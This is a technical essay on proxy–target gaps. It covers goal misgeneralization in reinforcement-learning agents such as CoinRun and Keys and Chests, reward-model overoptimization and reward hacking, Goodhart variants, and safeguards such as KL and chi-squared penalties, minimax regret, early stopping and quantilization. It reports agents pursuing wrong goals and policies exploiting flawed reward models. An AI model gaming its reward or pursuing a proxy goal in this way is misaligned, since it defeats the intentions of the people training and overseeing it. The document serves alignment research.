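Like a forecast of a model's error, a forecast of the gap between a proxy objective and the intended target under larger shifts depends on an assumption about how a curve continues. Suppose every hospital records a severity score P for each patient, while the designer wants to predict the patient's actual severity T. For any prediction f, the root-mean-square errors satisfy

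√E[(T − f)²] ≤ √E[(P − f)²] + √E[(T − P)²].

Anchor regression fitted to the recorded score can limit the first term on the right, the error in predicting the record. Its guarantee does not cover the second term, the gap between the record and the illness, which depends on how hospitals keep their records. A model that predicts the record perfectly still has an error in predicting the illness equal to this gap.

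Training data can reveal a lot or nothing about the gap under a larger shift, depending on whether the training hospitals differed in the relevant direction and whether the gap grows linearly. The hospital calculations below are exact. Extending them to an agent that may have learned the wrong goal is an argument by analogy, because the theorems for anchor regression and its variants concern prediction errors.

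### A linear gap in a seen direction

Let s measure how far a hospital's recording habits depart from normal practice, and suppose that T − P = θs. Clinicians re-examine 10,000 patients, half of them at hospitals with s = 0.1 and half at hospitals with s = −0.1. Each examination measures the gap with noise of standard deviation 1. The standard error of the estimated slope is then

1/(0.1 × √10,000) = 0.1.

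The estimated gap at a hospital is the slope times s, so the estimation error is about 0.01 at the training shift but 0.5 at a shift of 5. If θ is 0.2, the true gap is 0.02 at the training shift and 1 at a shift of 5. Even if the estimate of θ were also exactly 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the gap at the larger shift would run from about 0 to 2.

Unlimited data would determine θ and therefore the gap at every shift, but collecting more data of the same kind is an inefficient way to estimate it. Reducing the error to 0.01 at a shift of 5 would take 25 million examinations at the present hospitals, but only 10,000 at hospitals with shifts of ±5.

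Ordinary training hardly distinguishes the record from the illness, because the gap adds only 0.0004 to the mean squared error, though it adds 1 at a shift of 5. If the clinicians' findings are the outcome, anchor regression can protect against a shift of that size with γ = 5²/0.1² = 2,500. But with only two hospitals of 5,000 patients each, sampling noise reduces the effective strength to about 1,667, which covers shifts up to 4.1.

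### A gap that opens outside the training range

Now suppose that record and illness agree exactly while s is between −1 and 1, and that the gap beyond this range is |s| − 1. This could happen if doctors record severity accurately until the financial pressure to report severe cases becomes strong enough. All training hospitals are inside the range. P and T are then the same number for every training patient, so for any model f and any loss function ℓ,

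ℓ(f(X), P) = ℓ(f(X), T).

The two losses match for every patient, so they also match in every average, at the worst hospital, in the anchor penalty at every γ, and at any training hospital held out for validation. At a shift of 5, however, a model of the record and a model of the illness differ by 4.

A linear analysis would give a precise but wrong estimate. With 10,000 examinations at shifts of ±1, the slope has a standard error of 0.01. The expected estimate of the gap at a shift of 5 would be 0, with a standard error of 0.05, but the true gap is 80 standard errors away. As with other nonlinear functions, only an assumption about the gap outside the training range can help. For example, if the slope is at most K, the gap at a shift of 5 is at most 4K.

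### A gap in an unseen direction

Sometimes the proxy and the target never vary separately in training. For example, in CoinRun, a video game for research on learning agents, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, the agent reaches the coin exactly when it reaches the end of the level.

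Let c be 1 if the agent has reached the coin and 0 otherwise, define e the same way for the end of the level, and write the reward as w₁c + w₂e. The training data determine only the sum, w₁ + w₂ = 10. The intended weights are (10, 0), a pure proxy has (0, 10), and (5, 5) fits equally well. The theorem in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* requires a limit on the length of the weight vector. With a limit of 10, reaching the end without the coin could be worth anything from 0 to 10. A predictor can keep its error to at most 5 by predicting 5, but an agent at a fork between the coin and the end of the level has to choose which to go to first.

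Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this situation using *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase the reward it receives. They trained neural-network agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels with the coin at the end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, even though the reward function had been correct throughout training. They call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent still acts competently after a shift but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

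An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way reached the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made Langosco and colleagues' agents much more likely to go for the coin, and doing so in more levels helped further. In the hospital example, a few large shifts can also help more than many small ones. With 200 examinations at shifts of ±5, the error at a shift of 5 would be 0.07, compared with 0.5 with 10,000 examinations at shifts of ±0.1.

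### Other agents and proxies

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese vary within a region around the corner during training. As the region grew, the agent became better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but it relied on the corner until the region was quite large. Of their experiments, this one is closest to the case where training includes small shifts in a given direction, although a network's response need not be linear.

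Much less variation was enough in a version of CoinRun from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level succeeded with coins anywhere.

Other experiments resemble the case where the proxy and the target diverge only outside the training range. In Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests task, an agent opens chests with keys and receives a reward for each chest. With k keys and c chests, it can open at most min(k, c) chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so this maximum always equalled the number of keys, and every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

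Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game where an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. Shields protect the agent but are worthless once the monsters are gone. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after it had destroyed the monsters. The agent caused this shift itself by destroying them. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

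They also gave a language model, Gopher, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown variables, in which the model asks for the value of each variable and then answers. Gopher handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were no unknowns, it asked questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. Asking for each unknown also means asking at least one question, except when a problem has no unknowns.

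In two further experiments, as in CoinRun, the proxy and the target did not vary separately during training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. Shah and colleagues report on an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had trained with a partner that knew the order. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe its own negative rewards, and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. This failure arose in an existing system that had not been built to produce it.

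The problem can also arise without a neural network. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant infers a traveller's preferences from past bookings, using a weighted sum of price, number of stops and night flights. Her choices fit both her real weights, (−1, −5, −3), and a second set, (1, −5, 2). Both sets penalise stops, but the second rewards higher prices and night flights, so an assistant that learns it can book the flight she would like least.

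### Finding rare cases with minimax regret

Training data may contain situations in which proxy and target diverge, but too few to affect the average much. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analysed this problem for agents in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A *level* is one configuration of the environment, such as a single maze, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than a threshold C. The researchers assume that in all other levels, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the target.

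Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in later use, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy on every level loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is at most ε, training that stops within ε of the best average return can produce this policy. If the policy loses more than C on average on distinguishing levels in later use, its average loss across all levels there is more than βC. For example, with α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, the average loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in later use.

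Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimizing *regret* instead, the shortfall from the best return possible in a level. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. In principle, a policy that observes the level can have zero regret everywhere. A policy within ε of this optimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including any that occurs later. This theorem applies directly to agents and does not assume linearity, but it requires that the adversary can choose distinguishing levels and that the reward in them is correct.

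The method resembles group DRO, but subtracting the best achievable result keeps it from concentrating on environments where nobody could do well.

The researchers compared ordinary training with regret-based training in three maze tasks. Ordinary training drew levels from a fixed distribution, with α set between 0.001% and 10%, and at 0% and 100% for comparison. One regret-based method, PLR⊥, stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also randomly edited them. The test used 256 distinguishing levels.

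| Task and proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese; proxy: go to the corner | About 10% | All versions succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Find cheese; proxy: go to a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at some shares too low for ordinary training |
| Open chests; proxy: collect keys | About 10% | Mixed: ACCEL held up at every positive share with exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

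The exact regret came from a program that solved each maze. The estimate used the best return any policy had achieved in the level so far. In the chest task, agents rarely happened to achieve a high return in distinguishing levels, so the estimate did not show how much return they were losing.

When training included no distinguishing levels (α = 0), the methods had none to amplify. ACCEL still prevented goal misgeneralization in some of these runs, but only when its edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. To handle a shift in an unseen direction, regret-based training therefore needs a simulator that can produce the missing variation and a reward function that scores it correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases.

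### Whether a missing guarantee predicts failure

Shah and colleagues note that, in their framework, proving that two goals fit the training data equally well does not show which one a learner will acquire. They also point out that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how common such failures are.

The result depends partly on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Pretraining and prior knowledge can have a similar effect. For example, a network that had encountered coins in many places before it played CoinRun might link the reward to the coin. An agent can therefore generalize correctly without any guarantee that it will, as did the agent that trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level, and Gopher on problems with one or three unknowns.

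But inductive bias can favour the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that rely on simpler features than the target or provide more frequent feedback. Collecting keys, for instance, happens earlier and more often than opening the last chest.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how predictable such biases are. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents learned a single object, and 96 learned one object and then another. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, running 100 trials for each of 276 object pairs. Some objects had colours or shapes that never occurred in training.

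The agents usually chose by shape more than colour. Their preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned less about the second goal's new feature. Pretraining could therefore preserve an old proxy as well as favour the intended target.

Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. They fitted its 57 parameters to 298 agents. Some of these agents had trained with irrelevant objects in the maze. The model predicted choices better than the alternatives they tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages.

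This is good evidence that generalization is partly predictable, at least in this setting. However, the researchers fitted the model to choices between objects that differed in colour and shape. They learned about the bias from tests that varied the features separately, and the original training had no such tests. Using the model for a new system requires assuming that the new system has similar biases.

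It is risky to assume that even similar systems will favour the same feature. Brown and Young's agents mostly favoured shape, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained to reach a yellow line, favoured colour and chose a yellow gem over a red line. Both teams trained convolutional networks in mazes with the same algorithm, PPO, but the objects, colours and network designs differed, and any of these could explain the different results. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so they could not measure how much the result varies between runs.

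### Prediction errors and goals

A second objection is that the theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues bounds the squared error of a linear predictor, while an agent chooses actions that affect what it encounters next. The theorem's numbers therefore do not apply directly to agents. For an agent, √γ does not measure how large a shift is safe, and the loss need not grow with the square of the shift.

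The argument about identical training losses does not depend on squared error. If two policies choose the same actions in every training situation, they receive the same rewards, whatever the reward function is. Those rewards therefore cannot distinguish the policies, although a training method's inductive bias may favour one. The minimax-regret theorem shows that worst-case guarantees for agents are possible when the distinguishing levels are available.

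It is less clear what it means for a network to have a goal. Shah and colleagues require only that an agent's behaviour be consistent with pursuing one, not that the network represent it internally. Behaviour can be fairly consistent in this sense. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice for 89.73% of held-out pairs.

A single system can contain more than one proxy. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on those values. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, as if its goal were to move right rather than to reach the wall.

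The analogy with prediction may also understate the possible harm. Some networks' errors are limited because their predictions drift towards a constant, but a competent agent can do worse than one that acts at random, as the agent that followed the wrong partner did. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using a model of its environment and a biased estimate of reward. Improving the model of the environment would make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

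### Evidence about a particular system

The most useful evidence is a set of training cases in which the proxy and the target disagree, together with the correct outcome or reward for each. The designer can use these cases to estimate the gap and calculate how the error it causes grows under larger shifts. Without such cases, the designer cannot tell whether the gap is zero everywhere, appears outside the training range or lies in an unseen direction, even with more data of the same kind.

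Tests slightly outside the range can detect a gap that already exists there. In the hospital example, 100 examinations at a shift of 2 would measure the gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1. Tests at several distances would also show whether the gap follows a straight line. But a test at a shift of 2 would not detect a gap that begins at a shift of 3.

For a direction of shift not seen in training, the designer has to vary the proxy and the target separately, as the researchers did by moving the coin, and must guess which features matter. Shah and colleagues note that any feature that stayed fixed throughout training could be relevant, such as the absence of a pandemic. A scheduling assistant trained before 2020 might have learned to book restaurants when its user wanted to meet friends in whatever way she preferred.

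The test also needs a baseline for accidental success. To show that the CoinRun agent's 59.13% is really higher than the baseline's 55.50%, a designer would need about 1,500 independent levels for each, which would make the difference twice its standard error. Far fewer levels would be enough to distinguish an agent that clearly aimed for the coin from the baseline.

Training the same network several times is a weak way to check whether it has learned the intended goal. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the misgeneralization was consistent across random starting points, so agreement between runs is not evidence that they all learned the intended goal. Disagreement would be more informative because it would show that neither the training data nor the learning method's bias determines which goal the network learns.

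New situations without rewards can show that two features no longer occur together, but not which one the designer intended. *CoinRun* describes an agent, ACE, that continued learning without reward information in levels where the coin had been moved, and that generalized correctly. Those levels would have looked the same if the intended goal had been the end of the level rather than the coin, so ACE's success must also depend on some preference in the method or its design, which may not suit another task.

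## Optimization as a source of shifts larger than those in training

In most of the examples so far, something outside the system caused the shift, such as researchers moving the coin in CoinRun or a new hospital having a different policy. The agent that kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters was an exception, because its own actions had changed its situation. Optimization often causes a shift too. Selecting the outputs that score highest on a proxy objective, or training a system to produce them, moves the outputs away from those on which the proxy matched the intended target.

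This is one form of *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms. In *extremal* Goodhart, selecting strongly for a high measure reaches states where the measure's usual relation to the target no longer holds. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is the target plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects favourable noise. In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between measure and target, as when a teacher changes the grades instead of teaching. In *adversarial* Goodhart, other agents exploit the measure for their own goals, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

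Extremal Goodhart can have two causes. The assumed relation may be a simplification that is nearly right in the observed range, like a straight line fitted to a gentle curve. Or the relation itself may change beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

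### How selection creates its own shift

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that scores responses and is trained on people's comparisons between pairs of them. The simplest way to optimize against it is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The usual measure of optimization strength is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the optimized policy π from a reference policy π₀, such as the language model before optimization:

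KL = E_π[log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

This is the logarithm of the factor by which each response y has become more likely, averaged over responses from the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n, let u be the share of reference responses that score lower than a given response. Under the reference policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

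KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 8.2 nats at n = 10,000. If the scores are Gaussian, the selected response scores on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean at n = 100 and 3.85 at n = 10,000. A training set of 10,000 ordinary responses would contain, on average, fewer than one that scores more than 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

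The direction of a shift matters as well as its size. In anchor regression, the worst shift for a model depends on that model's errors, and data from a new hospital would shift in that direction only by coincidence. Optimization makes such harmful shifts much more likely because it favours high proxy scores, including those that are too high by mistake.

### The reward-model experiments of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as optimization against a proxy gets stronger. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against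 the proxies, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. They call this *overoptimization*. With d = √KL, the gold reward relative to the starting policy followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The table shows an illustrative best-of-n case with α = 1 and β = 0.2. It assumes that the proxy reward equals d, since Gao and colleagues found that proxy rewards eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

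| Responses sampled (n) | KL (nats) | Proxy reward (d) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or n of about 1,400, where it is only half the proxy reward. Stopping early loses little true reward, because n = 100 already gives 94% of the peak. But the peak's location is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the peak would be at d = 5, or n of about 200 billion.

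Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. However, this extended d only 30% beyond the fitted range, from about 2.4 to 3.2.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached higher gold rewards. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on fewer did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

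Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize, so KL is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the gold reward at a given KL. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

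They attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, the expected gold reward would still rise with the proxy, at a rate of

Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

Noise of this kind makes the gains smaller than they appear but can't reverse them. The gains could reverse, for example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, so that the reward model kept favouring length after extra length had stopped helping.

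Training a new reward model on the policy's latest outputs brings those outputs within its training range. If k successive reward models each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gold reward of βd·log k. A second reward model would add 0.69βd, but a tenth would add only 0.11βd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization with diminishing gains.

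### What newer studies find

Some newer methods train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization in these methods too. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

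In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with newer models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. Best-of-n's highest gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

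This growth is very slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling it would require raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The exact form is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse in every setting.

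Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward for a simplified model in which rewards are independent and Gaussian. With standard deviation σ and a KL limit of K, the limit is

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With few comparisons, the data limit the gain, and a larger K can't increase it further. They therefore recommend letting the KL limit grow with log(pM). In this model, a proxy that equals the expected true reward given the data never leads to overoptimization, because its average always matches that of the true reward. Real reward models fall short of this ideal.

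Larger models appear to reduce the problem without removing it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites an earlier result in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still exploited flaws in the reward at a rate of 11.9% under the best conditions, with clean data and a reward that took the correct answer into account. With a weaker reward, the signal still pointed in the wrong direction on average, even at this size.

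A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is also not enough to predict how well a policy trained against it will perform. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their verdicts, treats the two as separate measurements and credits the distinction to earlier work. These studies cover models of modest size, and none measures overoptimization in the largest current systems.

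### When a KL limit protects

The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A KL limit stops the policy from moving too far from the reference, but whether this keeps the average error small depends on how large the rare errors are.

If X has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ under the reference policy, a policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference can raise the average of X by at most σ√(2K), the minimum of K/t + tσ²/2 over t > 0. Aouad and colleagues use the same argument to bound the gain in true reward. With σ = 0.1 and K = 8.2, the average error can rise by at most 0.41, so if a policy's proxy reward has risen by more than that, its true reward has also risen. The bound does not require V and X to be independent.

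Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a limit of this kind exists whenever the error is *light-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential e^(−tx). There is no limit if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that this probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

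The table illustrates the proof with a policy that copies the reference policy but sometimes gives a response with a very large error x, just often enough to raise the average error by 10. Under the reference policy, such a response has probability e^(−x) in the light-tailed case and x⁻³ in the heavy-tailed case.

| Error x | Share of such responses | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
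| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.02 |

The KL falls towards zero as x grows if the tail is heavy, but it does not fall if the tail is light, because more extreme responses are then so much rarer. In the last row, the policy is identical to the reference in 99.9% of cases, so its true reward is almost unchanged even though its proxy reward is 10 higher.

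Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without bound as the KL penalty gets weaker. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed shows that these conditions do not always hold, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the tail of the discrepancy determines whether overoptimization is useless for the true goal or harmful to it.

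Kwa and colleagues examined two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score very highly. Using the best text they found in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but do not prove it, and future reward models may differ. The theorem for heavy tails also shows only that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, not that training will find them.

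### Low training error and high regret

A reward model can have a very low training error and still lead to high regret in true reward. Suppose a reward model is exact except for one kind of worthless response, which it overrates by 10 and which the reference policy gives once in a million responses. Its root-mean-square error is then 10 × √0.000001 = 0.01, and a sample of 100,000 responses has about a 90% chance of containing no such response. But a policy that always gives this response gets a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of 0. If a good response would have been worth 5, the regret is 5.

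The KL of this policy is log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. If the errors were Gaussian with the same root-mean-square size, the KL bound would limit the average error to 0.05 instead of 10. An analyst who knew only the training error and the KL could not tell the two cases apart.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build this possibility into their definition of a proxy, which requires only that the proxy and true rewards be positively correlated over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount in states and actions that the base policy rarely or never visits. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commuting times under normal driving, but a policy that maximizes average speed could make commutes longer. They define *reward hacking* as optimizing such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base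 policy gets.

Their remedy is to penalize the *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) instead of KL. It is the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities under the base policy, minus 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in policy can raise the average error by at most

s·√χ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the error under the base policy. In the one-in-a-million example, χ² is about a million and s is 0.01, so the bound is 10, exactly the error that occurs. Limiting χ² to 100 would keep the average error below about 0.1. In the heavy-tailed table, χ² rises from about 10,000 to a million while KL falls, so a χ² limit would exclude those policies. The bound is useless if the variance of the error is infinite, which very heavy tails can cause.

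Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy reward minus a χ² penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be smaller when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward. They apply the penalty to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. They estimate the χ² divergence with an additional neural network. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model training, penalizing differences in state visits gave a higher true reward than penalizing differences in actions alone. The designer still has to choose the penalty's strength, and the correct value depends on the proxy's correlation with a true reward that nobody observes directly.

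### Stopping before the true reward falls

Early stopping avoids overoptimization if the designer knows when to stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied overoptimization in small simulated environments, using proxies that ranged from almost identical to the true reward to almost unrelated to it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and typically kept rising in the rest.

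Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be represented by a vector of how often it takes each action in each state. Its expected reward is the inner product of this vector with a vector of rewards, and the vectors that policies can achieve form a many-sided solid. Optimization moves the vector towards higher proxy reward until it reaches a face of the solid. From there it can only move along the surface, which can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

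The true reward rises as long as the direction of movement is less than 90° from the true reward vector. Suppose the designer knows that the proxy and true reward vectors are at most 30° apart. Movement within 60° of the proxy vector then cannot lower the true reward, because it is at most 90° from the true reward vector. Optimization should stop when every direction that would still increase the proxy is more than 60° from the proxy vector.

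Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping in this way avoids the decline if the assumed limit on the angle is correct. If the angle is really 45°, a step at 59° from the proxy can be 104° from the true reward and reduce it. Training data alone cannot provide this limit, just as it cannot provide the bound on the causal coefficients that Kostin and colleagues need for unseen directions. Stopping early can also miss gains when the proxy is better than assumed.

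### A KL limit compared with γ

A KL limit and the strength parameter γ both limit how far a distribution may move from a reference. However, they measure distance differently. Suppose the predictors have a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, and a shift v changes only their mean. A KL limit of K allows all shifts with

vᵀΣ⁻¹v ≤ 2K.

These shifts form an ellipsoid shaped by ordinary variation under the reference. It extends in every direction in which individual cases vary, even if all training environments had the same mean in that direction. The set that γ defines is shaped by differences between the training environments, so it has zero width in directions in which their means did not differ.

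In the earlier two-drug example, all training hospitals used the same protocol for the second drug, but individual doses varied with a standard deviation of 1. If the doses are Gaussian, raising every dose of the second drug by 2 produces a KL divergence of only 2 nats, about the same as best-of-20 sampling. Anchor regression's guarantee does not cover this shift at any γ, and the shift can add 16 to the model's risk.

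Neither guarantee implies the other, because anchor regression's guarantee can also cover a shift that a KL limit excludes. Suppose the average dose at each training hospital is 1 unit above or below the reference mean, but doses vary around the reference mean with a standard deviation of only 0.1. At γ = 5, anchor regression's guarantee covers a shift of √5. The KL of this shift is 5/(2 × 0.01) = 250 nats, so a limit of 10 nats would exclude it.

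A KL limit has the practical advantage that developers can enforce it, because they control how far they optimize a policy. Nobody can keep a new hospital's data within the shifts that γ allows. However, anchor regression's theorem bounds the prediction error itself, while a KL limit bounds the reward error only with a further assumption about the tails of that error.

### Quantilization

Quantilization limits how much likelier any single outcome can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The abstract quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. A *quantilizer* draws at random from the top fraction q of actions under a reference distribution P, instead of choosing the action with the highest expected score. In the formula from *Parametrically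 Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), an outcome x above the threshold has probability P(x)/q, and outcomes below it have probability zero.

No outcome therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under P. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm under P)/q.

If ordinary traders cause a crash once in a million trades, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 trades. This bound holds however wrong the proxy is and however heavy the tail of its errors. A KL limit gives no such bound. The policy in the second row of the heavy-tailed table makes a one-in-a-billion response ten million times as likely, with a KL of only 0.15.

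Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap, because its density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never above n. Yet in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward fell when n became large. A cap limits how much more likely rare harms can become, but it does not ensure that the selected outputs are better than the reference.

The guarantee also depends on a reference distribution that is already safe enough, and it weakens over a series of decisions. If an agent makes ten choices with q = 0.1 for each, a sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference. Applying the quantilizer once to whole plans avoids this, but the agent then has to find good plans by sampling from the reference.

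Quantilization's main drawback is that its cap limits successes as well as harms. If proxy scores are Gaussian, the average score is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean at q = 0.01 and 4.0 at q = 0.0001, so allowing a hundred times as much harm raises the average by only about half. The cap is far more limiting on hard tasks. If the reference policy finds a correct proof once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds one at most once in ten million. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers as a cost-effective safety measure for this kind of reason, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution. That objection is strongest for tasks that require outputs far better than the reference policy's, and much weaker where the reference already performs well and a rare failure would be very harmful.
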